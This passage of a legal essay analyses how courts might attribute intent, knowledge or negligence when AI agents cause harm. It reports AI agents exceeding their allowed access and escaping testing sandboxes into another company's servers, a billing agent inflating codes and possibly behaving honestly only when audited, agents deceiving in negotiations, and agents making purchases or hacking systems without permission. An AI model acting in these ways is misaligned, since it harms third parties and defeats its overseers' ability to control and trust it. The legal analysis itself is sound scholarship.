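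Diamantis is describing the company's state of mind, which is already a legal invention, so he doesn't need to show that software is conscious. His argument also shows that the existing rule can have odd results. If a hospital replaces its billing clerk with an agent, it will probably have better records of how each code was chosen, but the law will treat it as knowing less than before. In a later article, *Employed Algorithms* (2022), he reached a similar result with a different argument, proposing that a company should answer for an algorithm as it does for an employee if it substantially controls and benefits from the algorithm.

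The difficulty is deciding what the equivalent company with human employees would have known. A clerk who regularly chooses codes that pay too much almost certainly knows what she is doing, because she understands the codes and could have made mistakes in either direction. An agent might produce the same pattern because of a flaw in its training. The comparison therefore depends on which human the court decides the agent most resembles. The hospital is guilty if the court imagines a dishonest clerk, but not if it imagines a badly trained one.

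### A formula for what a company knows

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to make the idea measurable. On this account, a company knows a fact if it can find the fact quickly and reliably. Each available search receives a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − e) ÷ (1 + T/R)

Here T is the average time the search takes, R is a reference time that depends on the context, and e is the chance of a wrong answer. The answer can be wrong because the search misses the right documents, an AI system misstates what they contain, or the final check fails. If these errors are independent, the chance that the answer is right, 1 − e, is the product of the chances that each stage works. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available search, and the company "knows" the fact if this score reaches a threshold.

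Suppose the hospital could ask an AI system whether its billing codes match its treatment files. The search takes 2 seconds and the reference time is 10 seconds, so the hospital's speed score is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/10), or about 0.83. The three stages fail 5, 2 and 3 percent of the time, so the probability that the answer is right is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.90. The overall score is 0.83 × 0.90, or about 0.75. This is above a threshold of 0.7, so the hospital counts as knowing that its codes are false. If the final check failed 15 percent of the time, the score would drop to about 0.66, and the hospital would not count as knowing.

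Perrier connects the scores to existing legal categories:

- A company has actual knowledge if it ran a sufficiently good search.
- It has constructive knowledge, meaning that it should have known, if such a search was available and it never ran it.
- It is willfully blind if it deliberately avoided a quick and reliable search.
- It is reckless if it relied on a system despite clear evidence that the system was unreliable.

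To illustrate the formula, Perrier invented two firms and gave each the same 62 documents, some of which used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. One firm searched by keyword, while the other used an AI search that looked for related meanings and then had a language model check the results. The AI search scored about 0.83 on all four test questions, but the keyword search scored zero on two because it missed the relevant documents.

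The other two results show a problem with the formula. The keyword search found everything needed in about six seconds, but it scored only about 0.63, which is below the threshold. It would be strange to tell a court that a company did not know something it could correctly look up in six seconds. The low score follows from the choice of reference time, which the published scores imply was 10 seconds. With that reference time, a compliance report that takes ten minutes to run would score less than 0.02, yet Perrier elsewhere treats such a report as giving a company actual knowledge. Whoever sets the reference time and the threshold can therefore largely decide what the company knew, and the formula offers no way to choose them.

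Perrier's category of constructive knowledge also goes further than many statutes allow. Someone who should have known a fact, but didn't, does not commit a crime that requires knowing it. In *Science Applications*, the D.C. Circuit rejected pooled knowledge because it was this kind of "loose constructive knowledge".

### Knowing everything in the logs

If a company legally knows everything its systems record, it knows far more than any organization could act on. OpenAI, for example, would have known about the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening, because its agents described the attack in their records, even though nobody at the company noticed it until days later.

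Perrier's formula partly addresses this objection by giving a low score to information that is slow or difficult to find. But it measures only the time and effort needed to answer a question, and thinking of the question is often harder. Once someone asks whether any agent has entered Hugging Face's servers, a search may be quick. Before July, nobody at OpenAI had much reason to ask about Hugging Face specifically, though they did have reason to ask whether agents were getting onto the internet, since some already had. An obvious question for a hospital is whether its bills are accurate.

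A narrower rule would be easier to defend: a court could treat a company as knowing what an AI system finds when the company assigned the system to look for it. Suppose the hospital used a second agent to check invoices, and that agent flagged thousands of false codes in a report that nobody opened. The hospital would have little basis to object if a court treated it as knowing about them, since the law already attributes to a company what a human auditor learns on the job. This rule would exclude facts that appear only in an agent's working notes.

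Collective knowledge is most useful for laws that punish a company for knowing something and failing to act, such as the reporting duty in *Bank of New England*. For other offenses, it can show at most that the company was aware of what its agent was doing when it let the agent continue. Even a generous rule about collective knowledge would not establish the intent that the hacking, health care fraud and spoofing statutes require, because a company can know about a break-in without intending it.

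### Senior managers in England

English law traditionally looked for a single "directing mind and will", usually a director or someone to whom the board had fully delegated its powers, rather than combining what different employees knew. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, decided in 1971, a shop had charged a customer full price for washing powder that Tesco was advertising at a discount. The store manager had not noticed that the discounted packs had run out. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a store manager was too junior for his fault to count as Tesco's own, so the company could blame him and avoid conviction.

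This rule favored large companies, where the people at the top seldom handle the details. Parliament widened it in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company is now guilty of fraud, bribery and certain other economic crimes if a senior manager commits one while acting within his actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole company or a substantial part of it. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, extends the test to all crimes.

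The wider rule would still not make the hospital guilty. Its finance director might well be a senior manager, but the rule requires her to have committed the fraud herself, and she did not know the codes were false. Parliament has increased the number of people whose guilt can make a company guilty, but one of them must still be guilty. England is stricter about who that person can be than the United States, where a junior clerk's guilt is enough.

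### Corporate culture in Australia

Australia's federal Criminal Code, enacted in 1995, comes closer to finding fault in the company itself. If an offense requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, a court attributes that state of mind to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorized or permitted the offense. Prosecutors can prove authorization or permission through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. They can also do so by showing that the company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the violation, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law.

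The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice within the company or the part of it where the offense took place. Because practice counts as well as policy, a hospital could not rely only on having told its agent to obey the law. If managers praised the rising revenue, ignored patients' complaints and never checked a sample of the billing codes, a prosecutor could argue that the hospital tolerated false billing.

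A prosecutor would face two obstacles. First, Australian prosecutors have seldom used the culture provisions, so it is unclear how much proof a court would require. Second, the Code attributes the forbidden act to a company only when an employee, agent or officer commits it, and its drafters had people in mind. A prosecutor would have to argue that the staff who ran the billing system submitted the invoices, or that the AI system was itself an "agent" in the legal sense.

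The Code allows courts to add up the conduct of several employees, but only to show that a company was negligent. Its drafters evidently saw that many small lapses can amount to carelessness, but they did not extend this reasoning to intent.

### Reading intent from a company's systems

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that a company shows its state of mind through the systems, policies and practices it adopts and keeps using. Under this theory, which she calls "systems intentionality", if a bank's fee system routinely charges customers for services they never receive, a court could infer the bank's intent from its choice to adopt and keep running that system, without finding an employee who planned the charges.

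This approach avoids the main weakness of collective knowledge because a system, unlike a collection of facts, is organized toward some result. It also suits automation, since a company's software is as much a part of its system as its staff manual.

Bant's work has influenced Australia's highest court. *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024) concerned Captain Cook College, which enrolled students in online courses paid for with government loans. To guard against unsuitable enrollments, the college had called each new student to check on them and had withdrawn inactive students before they owed any fees. It removed both safeguards when its revenue was falling. The High Court upheld a finding that this was unconscionable conduct, and Justice James Edelman drew on Bant's theory to explain how a company's systems can reveal its state of mind.

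However, the case was civil, and the result did not depend on the theory alone, because managers had also understood the risk to students when they removed the safeguards. A prosecutor who wanted to convict a company based on its systems, with no culpable manager, would be asking a court to go further.

An AI agent that learns is also a harder case than a college's enrollment process. The college chose a new process with a predictable effect. The hospital installed a system to bill accurately and profitably, and the agent turned it into one that bills falsely. On the first day, the false codes are a malfunction. Once the hospital has collected the money for six months and changed nothing, it is much easier to say that false billing is part of how the hospital works. Bant's theory does not specify when the malfunction becomes part of the hospital's system.

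OpenAI's testing system would be just as hard to classify. Its barriers are evidence that the company did not intend to enter other people's computers. A court that applied Bant's theory could still infer from the decision to resume testing after earlier escapes that OpenAI accepted the risk of more escapes, but accepting a risk is closer to recklessness than to intent.

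## Treating the agent's own aims as intent

Bant looks for intent in the systems a company chooses to run, while other scholars look for it in the AI agent itself. The hospital's billing agent replaced accurate codes with more expensive ones because those brought in more money. If a clerk had done that, most people would say she did it on purpose. Functional intent is intent inferred from such goal-directed behavior, whether or not the software is conscious. A court that accepted this idea could find an intent to defraud even though no employee had one, but it would still have to explain why the hospital should be liable for the agent's intent.

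### Proposals to convict the machine

The most radical proposal is to make the AI system itself a criminal defendant. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) sets out three models of liability for offenses committed through AI, and *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) explains them with examples.

Under "perpetration via another", the machine is an innocent agent, like a dog whose owner orders it to attack somebody, and the programmer or user who gave the order is guilty. Under "natural probable consequence", the programmer or user of a system built for a lawful purpose is liable for an offense it commits if that offense was a natural and probable result of what they did. Hallevy's example is a factory robot that wrongly classified a worker as a threat to its mission and pushed him into a machine, killing him. Under "direct liability",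 the AI system itself is guilty.

Perpetration via another would not cover the billing agent, because nobody told it to inflate the codes. Natural probable consequence would likely fail too. American courts normally use that rule against accomplices who knew some criminal scheme was under way, and Kingston doubts prosecutors could use it to convict the makers of a lawful program of a crime that requires knowledge.

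Direct liability doesn't require a human culprit, but the AI system itself must have a guilty mind unless the offense is one of strict liability. Kingston gives the example of a self-driving car that speeds. Even then, it is unclear how the system would be punished, or whether a malfunctioning program could plead something like insanity.

Hallevy, in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*, maintains that all three of his models fit "within the current definitions of criminal law." That is hard to accept for direct liability, since an AI system is not a person a prosecutor can charge. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam, in *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence*, raise the more basic objection that criminal law punishes only those capable of culpability. Supporters can answer that corporations are artificial too, and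 that a 2019 review of 25 Australian federal statutes, cited in Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, found 2,898 offenses that could apply to corporations.

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch examined this comparison in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), focusing on cases where an AI system causes harm and no identifiable criminal is behind it. They argued that a coherent case for punishing the system could be built from corporate liability and strict liability, and that a conviction might deter developers and express public condemnation. But they decided against punishing AI systems because it would require radical legal changes and might have serious drawbacks. They preferred modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, along with broader civil liability.

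### Intent as a way to allocate responsibility

Gervais and Nay also oppose convicting machines, but they think a machine's apparent intent can still matter. They start from the claim that courts have always used intent to decide which promises are binding, who deserves blame and who should bear a risk, not just to describe what someone was thinking.

Contract law is their clearest example. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. Modern statutes also recognize contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review. The decision to use the program for such transactions supplies the intent.

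Criminal courts also treat intent flexibly. They infer it from circumstances, and they impute an employee's intent to her company. Sometimes they construct it, as when a man shoots at one person, hits another, and the law treats him as having intended to harm the person he hit. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts should decide whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of the rule in question, and need not decide whether the system "really" has intentions.

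The obvious objection is that software has no mental states. The philosopher John Searle argued that any meaning a computer's states seem to have comes from the people who designed it. Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never required intent to originate in the entity itself, since a corporation's intent also comes from others.

This reply is convincing for contracts but much weaker for crimes. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette* to show that juries infer intent from circumstances, but the case is evidence against their position. The defendant behaved just like a thief, yet the Supreme Court still required the jury to consider what he believed. The jury's inference was a means of discovering his state of mind and could not replace it. The comparison with corporations has a similar flaw. The law attributes to a corporation the intent of a person who had it, but nobody at the hospital had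 the billing agent's aim of inflating codes.

Gervais and Nay accept much of this. They think punishment makes sense only for someone who can be blamed, so in criminal cases they would ask whether the people who deployed the agent were reckless. Their theory is therefore mainly useful in civil law.

To keep a finding of intent from implying too much, they separate three layers of analysis:

- **Status** is whether something is a legal person with rights of its own.
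- **Attribution** is whether the law should treat particular conduct as intentional, and who is responsible for it.
- **Governance** is the practical machinery for managing risk and compensating victims, such as regulation and insurance.

A court can decide whether to attribute intent without deciding the agent's legal status. It could hold that the hospital's false billing was intentional for the purposes of a civil suit while still treating the agent as property. A legislature could require hospitals to carry insurance for such losses, whatever the court decided about intent.

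### Five factors for the billing agent

Gervais and Nay offer five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They give no weights or thresholds. They expect the answer to vary, so the same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law.

| Factor | What a court would consider | The billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Whether the system chose its own methods without real-time human control | Strong: the hospital set a goal, and the agent chose to use inaccurate codes |
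| Goal persistence | Whether it adapted to obstacles and kept pursuing the same objective | Strong if it tried different codes after the government rejected some claims |
| Inducement of reliance | Whether its designers meant it to win people's trust | Weak: the government relies on invoices whoever prepares them |
| Opacity | Whether anyone can reconstruct why it acted | Depends on the agent's log |
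| Deployment context | Whether it works in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people | Strong: Gervais and Nay name health care as a high-risk field |

A court that used these factors could well treat the false billing as intentional in a civil case. But only autonomy and persistence, which Gervais and Nay also tested in experiments, are evidence of what the agent was aiming at, because working in health care just makes false bills more harmful.

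Opacity is an even stranger reason to find intent, because if nobody can work out why the agent chose a code, any conclusion about its aim is normally doubtful. Gervais and Nay worry that a company could escape liability by using a system it can't explain, so they would let courts draw inferences against the company. This is sensible when the company controlled the records and failed to keep them, but it penalizes bad record-keeping and doesn't show that the agent had a purpose.

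Even strong evidence of persistence may show an aim other than the one the law requires. An agent that keeps switching to better-paid billing codes is plainly pursuing money, but fraud requires an intent to deceive. The agent may have learned that certain codes pay more without internally representing them as false. If it billed accurately whenever it detected that a file was due for an audit, that would be stronger evidence of intent to deceive, because an agent that was merely bad at choosing codes would have no reason to treat those files differently.

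### From the agent's intent to the hospital

Even if a court finds that the agent intended to defraud the government, that finding alone makes nobody liable, because the agent is not a legal person. Gervais and Nay argue that responsibility passes to the company behind the machine. They cite *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a user was the company's own expressive activity. TikTok therefore could not rely on the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

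That decision treated the algorithm's output as TikTok's own conduct, but it did not attribute to TikTok a state of mind it lacked. To attribute the software's intent to the company as well, a court would probably have to extend respondeat superior to software, despite DeMott's objection that a program cannot be a legal agent.

Transferring the agent's intent to the hospital might also punish the hospital for bad luck. Two hospitals could buy the same agent, give it the same instructions and check its work equally often. One might then run short of money and its agent start inflating billing codes, while the other stays solvent and its agent bills honestly. Under this rule, only the first hospital has committed fraud, although the people at both made the same choices.

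Defenders of the theory can point out that employers already face this risk. Two hospitals may hire with equal care, yet only one ends up with a dishonest clerk. *New York Central* allowed a company to be convicted in such a case.

This is a good reply, but a dishonest clerk has committed a crime herself, and her employer's conviction is based on that crime. When only the software had the "intent", no person has done anything that should be called fraud, so the conviction would in effect be strict liability. That is a serious problem in a felony case, but a smaller one in a civil suit where the hospital mainly has to return money it should never have received.

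### Tracing blame through a graph

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, try to avoid this problem by using the machine's behavior as evidence about the people behind it. They call their approach a "permeable" legal fiction because they want courts to look through the AI system to the people who made and used it. Corporate personhood, by contrast, is "opaque" because the company often stands between an injured person and the company's owners.

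They would examine three features of the system, each as a substitute for something the law normally looks for in a person.

This approach uses an agent's *goal-directedness* as a substitute for intent. If a developer rewarded a system in training for getting around copyright protections, the reward is direct evidence that the developer wanted infringement. A goal such as maximizing user engagement regardless of the consequences is evidence only of recklessness or negligence.

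*Predictive processing* stands in for foresight. A developer whose system logged a warning about a risk can hardly call the harm unforeseeable, just as a drug company can't call a side effect unforeseeable if it appeared in the company's own trials.

Mukherjee and Chang use *safety architecture* as a substitute for care. They apply a formula from a 1947 negligence case, under which a defendant is careless if B < P × L. B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose checking a sample of invoices would cost the hospital $50,000 a year and prevent a 10 percent chance of $2 million in false billing. The expected loss is $200,000, which is more than the cost of checking, so the hospital is negligent if it doesn't check.

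To divide blame among several parties, they draw a graph. Its nodes are people, companies and AI systems, and its arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label describing the influence and a weight, such as light, moderate or heavy, based on the three features.

In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an AI agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other agents, called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang compare an ordinary user, who only requests the report, with one who tells CreatorBot to bypass the access restrictions on a competitor's research site.

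| Arrow | Assumed evidence | Weight with an ordinary user | Weight with the user who orders the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer → CreatorBot | Training rewarded fast data collection above legal compliance, logs warned of infringement, and the only safeguard was a simple blocklist | Heavy | Heavy |
| User → CreatorBot | The user's instructions | Light | Heavy |
| CreatorBot → ScraperBot | CreatorBot launched the copying agents by itself | None of its own | None of its own |

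The last arrow does not establish liability by itself, because CreatorBot cannot be liable. It connects the copying to the people whose choices led to it. The graph traces the copying to the developer in the case of the ordinary user, and to both the developer and the user in the other case.

The hospital's graph would have arrows from the developer to the billing agent, from the hospital to the agent, and from the agent to the government. The developer's arrow would be light if it sold a general model with no known tendency to inflate bills. The hospital's might be moderate, because it told the agent to maximize receipts and obey the law but never checked the results. It would become heavy if managers had ignored repeated warnings in the agent's log that codes lacked support.

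This helps organize evidence, and it treats the two equally careful hospitals alike because the same arrow would lead to each one's agent. But it does so by measuring the hospitals' own fault, so the agent's intent no longer plays any part. If nobody chose an illegal goal, the graph can show at most recklessness or negligence.

The weights also don't separate wanting the harm from extreme carelessness. Either can make an arrow heavy, but only the first can be fraud under section 1347. Mukherjee and Chang leave the weighing to the judge or jury, who would have to distinguish the two. Their legal support for inferring corporate intent is also thin. They rely on *Bank of New England*, in which the court combined what employees knew, but the D.C. Circuit has doubted that intent can be combined in the same way.

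Mukherjee and Chang would count both a system's warnings and the "embedded knowledge" in its training data as foresight. This creates another difficulty, because a model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every crime, so its developer could be said to have foreseen almost anything. Mukherjee and Chang leave it to courts to set a limit.

The method works best where the law does not require intent, as in three of the five case studies: a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, tenant-screening software that affected racial groups unequally, and the hiring software in *Mobley v. Workday*.

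### Legal duties without legal personhood

*Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and three coauthors, proposes making AI agents "legal actors". The law would recognize an agent's actions as its own and impose duties on it directly, without having to give it any rights.

The law already protects infants and comatose patients without expecting them to obey it. O'Keefe and his coauthors argue that, conversely, an agent able to read a statute and adjust its behavior can have duties even if it has no protected interests. We blame the stabber and not the knife, they write, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They acknowledge that the main historical example of people with duties but no rights is slavery, and they reject it as a model.

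Many duties depend on a state of mind. One of the article's two answers to this is that an AI agent may have the relevant mental states. An intention is arguably, in large part, a plan or disposition to act in ways that further some end, and software can have that without feeling anything. Courts could adopt practical rules, for example that an agent "knows" whatever information someone gave it for the task. They could also let a jury consider everything that shaped the agent's behavior, including its instructions, training and recorded reasoning.

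The other answer is to leave the mental state out. The Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanor to obtain property through a written statement that one knows is false or misleading, or while being reckless about whether it is. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain property complies with this law regardless of its mental state. For agents that do make them, O'Keefe and his coauthors suggest a parallel offense, written with an asterisk as "deceptive business practice*". An agent would commit it if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. The billing agent would have committed it if a reasonable coder with access to the same files would have expected the government to overpay.

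Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that recent California and New York statutes on advanced AI refer to the risk that a model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Kolt considers AI agents "de facto" subjects of law because their behavior either complies with the law or doesn't, whatever their legal status.

But these comparisons do not identify a defendant. The California and New York provisions describe risks and do not make the model guilty of theft. O'Keefe and his coauthors do not claim that their proposal should change the existing rules on liability for harm caused by AI agents. They mainly want the law to require people to build agents that obey the law. If the billing agent violated a rule against fraud*, the violation would show that something had gone wrong at the hospital, but the hospital would not be guilty of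 fraud unless a legislature passed a law to that effect.

### Whether intent leads to personhood

Once courts say that an agent has intentions and duties, somebody will probably argue that it should be a legal person. In 2017, the European Parliament recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. European Union advisory bodies rejected the idea, partly because it could help companies evade liability. A court could hold an AI system with legal personhood liable instead of its maker, and if the system had no money, the victim could not collect damages.

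Gervais and Nay give three reasons why attributing intent to an agent need not lead to legal personhood. A finding of intent applies only to one legal question at a time, whereas personhood brings many consequences at once. Liability goes to the company or person behind the agent. The agent also gains no right to own property, sue or claim constitutional protection.

These distinctions are sound, but they may not hold politically. O'Keefe and his coauthors concede that once agents are economically, socially and legally significant, people may be strongly tempted to give them rights too.

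A more immediate danger is that defendants will use the agent's intent to excuse themselves. Gervais and Nay want to prevent this, and California's AB 316 already limits such defenses. But if a court in a fraud prosecution found that the agent meant to deceive, the hospital's staff could say that it deceived them too.

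## Replacing intent with standards of care or strict liability

If liability did not depend on anyone's intentions, the hospital's staff would gain nothing by blaming a deceitful agent. The government would have to prove only that the invoices were false, or that the hospital had been careless in letting the agent send them. Courts have long applied such rules to sellers of bad milk and owners of dangerous dogs, and several scholars want to extend them to AI agents.

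### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin argue that today's AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, so a law that depends on intention may never apply to the programs' actions. In their view, responsibility lies with the people and companies that design, deploy and profit from the programs, not with the programs themselves. They treat an AI program as an agent that has no intentions but creates risks for others, and argue that the people who use it should answer for those risks.

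Courts already have two ways to handle hidden or missing intent. They can ascribe intent, as tort law does when it treats a person who knew that harm was substantially certain as if he had wanted it. Or they can ignore what a person was thinking and compare his conduct with an objective standard, as they do in negligence cases.

Ayres and Balkin would use both methods. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, the people who design, maintain and use the program would instead have to act reasonably. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does from a trustee, a firm that used AI for the job would owe the same high level of care. Replacing a person with an AI agent should not reduce the care owed.

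The presumption of intent is the weaker part of this proposal, and an objective standard does not need it. The tort rule that Ayres and Balkin cite in support covers people who *know* that harm is substantially certain, and many foreseeable harms are far from certain. In a criminal trial, the presumption would also revive the reasoning the Supreme Court rejected in *Morissette*, where the trial judge had treated the taking itself as proof of intent.

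Proponents of dropping the intent requirement argue mainly that it exists to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some awareness of how threatening they were, because people unsure of where the line is might otherwise censor themselves. They argue that an AI program has no liberty to protect and cannot censor itself out of fear of a lawsuit.

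This is a good argument for making companies pay damages, but it is much less convincing for serious crimes. As Ayres and Balkin insist, the real parties are always human beings and their companies. If careless deployment could send the hospital's finance director to prison for fraud, her liberty is at stake, and she has the same claim to protection as any other defendant. Their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, are mainly civil matters.

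Four standards could replace intent:

| Standard | What a claimant or prosecutor must prove | Likely defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, and this caused foreseeable harm | The developer for design and testing, the deployer for access and monitoring, or the user for instructions |
| Strict liability | The defendant's agent caused the harm | Whichever party the rule names |
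| Product liability | The product was defective when sold, and the defect caused the harm | The developer or another seller |
| Recklessness or endangerment at deployment | The defendant knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway | Whoever decided to deploy the agent |

### Negligence in building and running an agent

Ayres and Balkin would require developers of language models to choose training data carefully, filter harmful output, test for risks, and update their systems as new problems appear. Warning users would not excuse a careless design. A deployer's duties would be more practical. The hospital, for example, could have checked a sample of its agent's billing codes.

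A plaintiff suing for negligence over the Hugging Face intrusion would not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. A jury would consider whether a reasonable company would have resumed testing on July 7, two days after discovering that its agents had taken control of an internal service. The earlier escapes would make it difficult for OpenAI to argue that another one was unforeseeable.

But negligence also protects careful defendants. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, had been "defrauding and embezzling funds" from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and ABA Journal reports that Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled against him in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that he lost on three independent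 grounds, one of which was that he could not prove even negligence. According to AEI, OpenAI had taken reasonable care to make false answers less likely and had warned users that they might still get some.

Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it knew ChatGPT made mistakes. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's reply that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable "no matter the care it took". By that reasoning, a hospital that properly checked its agent's work and still missed the false codes would not be negligent, so negligence only partly closes the liability gap.

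It can also be hard to decide whose negligence caused the harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. That customer might blame the user, the company that supplied the agent or the developer of the underlying model, and each of them could blame the others.

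Victims who are partly at fault can lose their right to compensation. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, after he had logged it into his grocery account. In four states and the District of Columbia, a claimant who is even one percent to blame recovers nothing, while 33 other states bar recovery only if the claimant's share of the blame reaches about half. OpenAI might similarly argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault, since OpenAI's agents got in partly through Hugging Face's security flaws.

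More basically, nobody has settled what reasonable care for an AI agent involves. Haykel suggests shifting the burden of proof. If a victim showed that the harm resulted from a departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the developer would be liable unless it proved that it had complied or taken reasonable safeguards. This would help victims who cannot see inside a developer's systems, but it would work least well where no best practice exists yet.

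Courts can set a standard of care before the industry agrees on one. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because his tugs lacked working radios, although most tugs at the time did not carry them. OpenAI's observation that every major lab has trouble containing agents is therefore not a complete defense. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. A court might be able to do the same when an agent breaks into another company's servers.

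### Strict liability and defective products

Strict liability avoids the argument over reasonable care. Gervais and Nay compare AI systems with animals, which also pursue goals and adapt to obstacles. The law makes keepers strictly liable for harm done by wild animals, and by other animals they know to be abnormally dangerous, whatever the animal intended. If courts treated AI agents the same way, OpenAI would resemble the owner of a dog that had already bitten someone, because its staff had seen agents escape in May. Gervais and Nay add that people design an AI system's objectives, which makes its conduct easier to trace to them.

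Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American judges who think AI benefits society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Victims would have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while norms are still emerging. Calo nevertheless expects negligence suits to push companies toward better testing, as they have in computer security. Legislatures could still impose strict liability. Ayres and Balkin cite a 2023 Senate bill that would have imposed it for securities violations involving AI, with an exception for firms that took reasonable steps to prevent them.

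Lawyers often call existing product liability law strict because the victim need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. But to decide whether a design is defective, courts usually weigh its risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was available. In practice, this is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care.

Courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service, which product liability does not cover. Gervais and Nay see this changing for consumer software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida federal court allowed a chatbot sold by subscription to count as a product. In 2020, an appeals court had ruled that a risk-assessment tool used by judges was not a product. The hospital's billing agent, which a professional customer uses for office work, might or might not count as one. In the European Union, a directive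 that takes effect in December 2026 will make it easier to win compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

Even if AI agents are products, product liability fits the main examples badly. It generally covers injuries and property damage, while false billing causes only financial loss. In the Hugging Face case, nearly all the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never sold.

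### Recklessness when the agent is deployed

Gervais and Nay propose that criminal law focus on the decision to deploy an agent instead of the moment it causes harm. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the developer or deployer was reckless in releasing the agent, but not that anyone foresaw the particular act.

Gervais and Nay argue that research is making it harder for companies to claim ignorance of how agents behave. In 50 trials where they gave agents successive obstacles, no agent abandoned its original objective, even when it could not carry it out. Some agents tried a different programming language or wrote their own cryptographic code. In a separate experiment, agents used deception in negotiations. Gervais and Nay reason that a company that knows of such results can hardly treat an agent's next improvisation as an unforeseeable accident.

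But published experiments show only that the hospital's managers could have learned of the risk. If they did not know of it, they were at most negligent. Gervais and Nay suggest that skipping available stress tests could support an inference of awareness, but failing to run them would not by itself be willful blindness under *Global-Tech*.

Another option is an endangerment offense, which punishes creating a risk even if no harm follows. The Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanor to recklessly place another person in danger of death or serious injury. False invoices and stolen code rarely create that kind of danger, so legislatures would need to write a new offense for AI agents. Gervais and Nay warn that a broad offense could discourage innovation, and they would limit the offense to high-risk uses.

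Under such a law, a case against OpenAI would depend on what its staff believed on July 7. They had closed the holes they had found. If they honestly thought the agents could no longer get out, they were not reckless, however poor their judgment. If they doubted the repairs and went ahead anyway, a jury could convict the company even if every agent had stayed inside.

### Spoofing under European law

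The European Union has already removed intent from part of its law on market manipulation. According to Cornerstone Research's *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* (2024), the EU and Britain have no specific spoofing offense like the American one and treat spoofing as general market manipulation. Under *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), the Market Abuse Regulation, manipulation includes placing an order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. The regulation expressly covers cancellations and algorithmic trading.

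This provision does not mention the trader's state of mind. By contrast, the same article's rule on spreading false information applies only to people who knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. *Market manipulation prohibition under REMIT* reports that France's highest administrative court confirmed in 2021 that a regulator need not prove manipulative intent under a similar regulation for energy markets.

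Suppose a European firm deployed Byrd's learning trader, which placed bids it did not need so that other traders would push up the price. A regulator could use the order records to show that the bids made demand look stronger than it was. To escape liability, the firm would have to prove both that it had legitimate reasons beyond wanting a profit and that its conduct followed a market practice the regulator had accepted. The regulation could also apply to Cartea and colleagues' market maker, whose strategy sometimes favored having its misleading orders filled, and to Tsaknaki and colleagues' trader, which pushed up prices without canceling any orders.

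Intent may still matter indirectly, since a spoofer's order is misleading because he doesn't want to trade. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) accordingly says that its examples of suspicious practices are not manipulation in themselves. With a learning agent, a regulator would have to rely on patterns like those in *Coscia*, such as large orders that almost never fill, but it would not have to connect the pattern to any person's plan.

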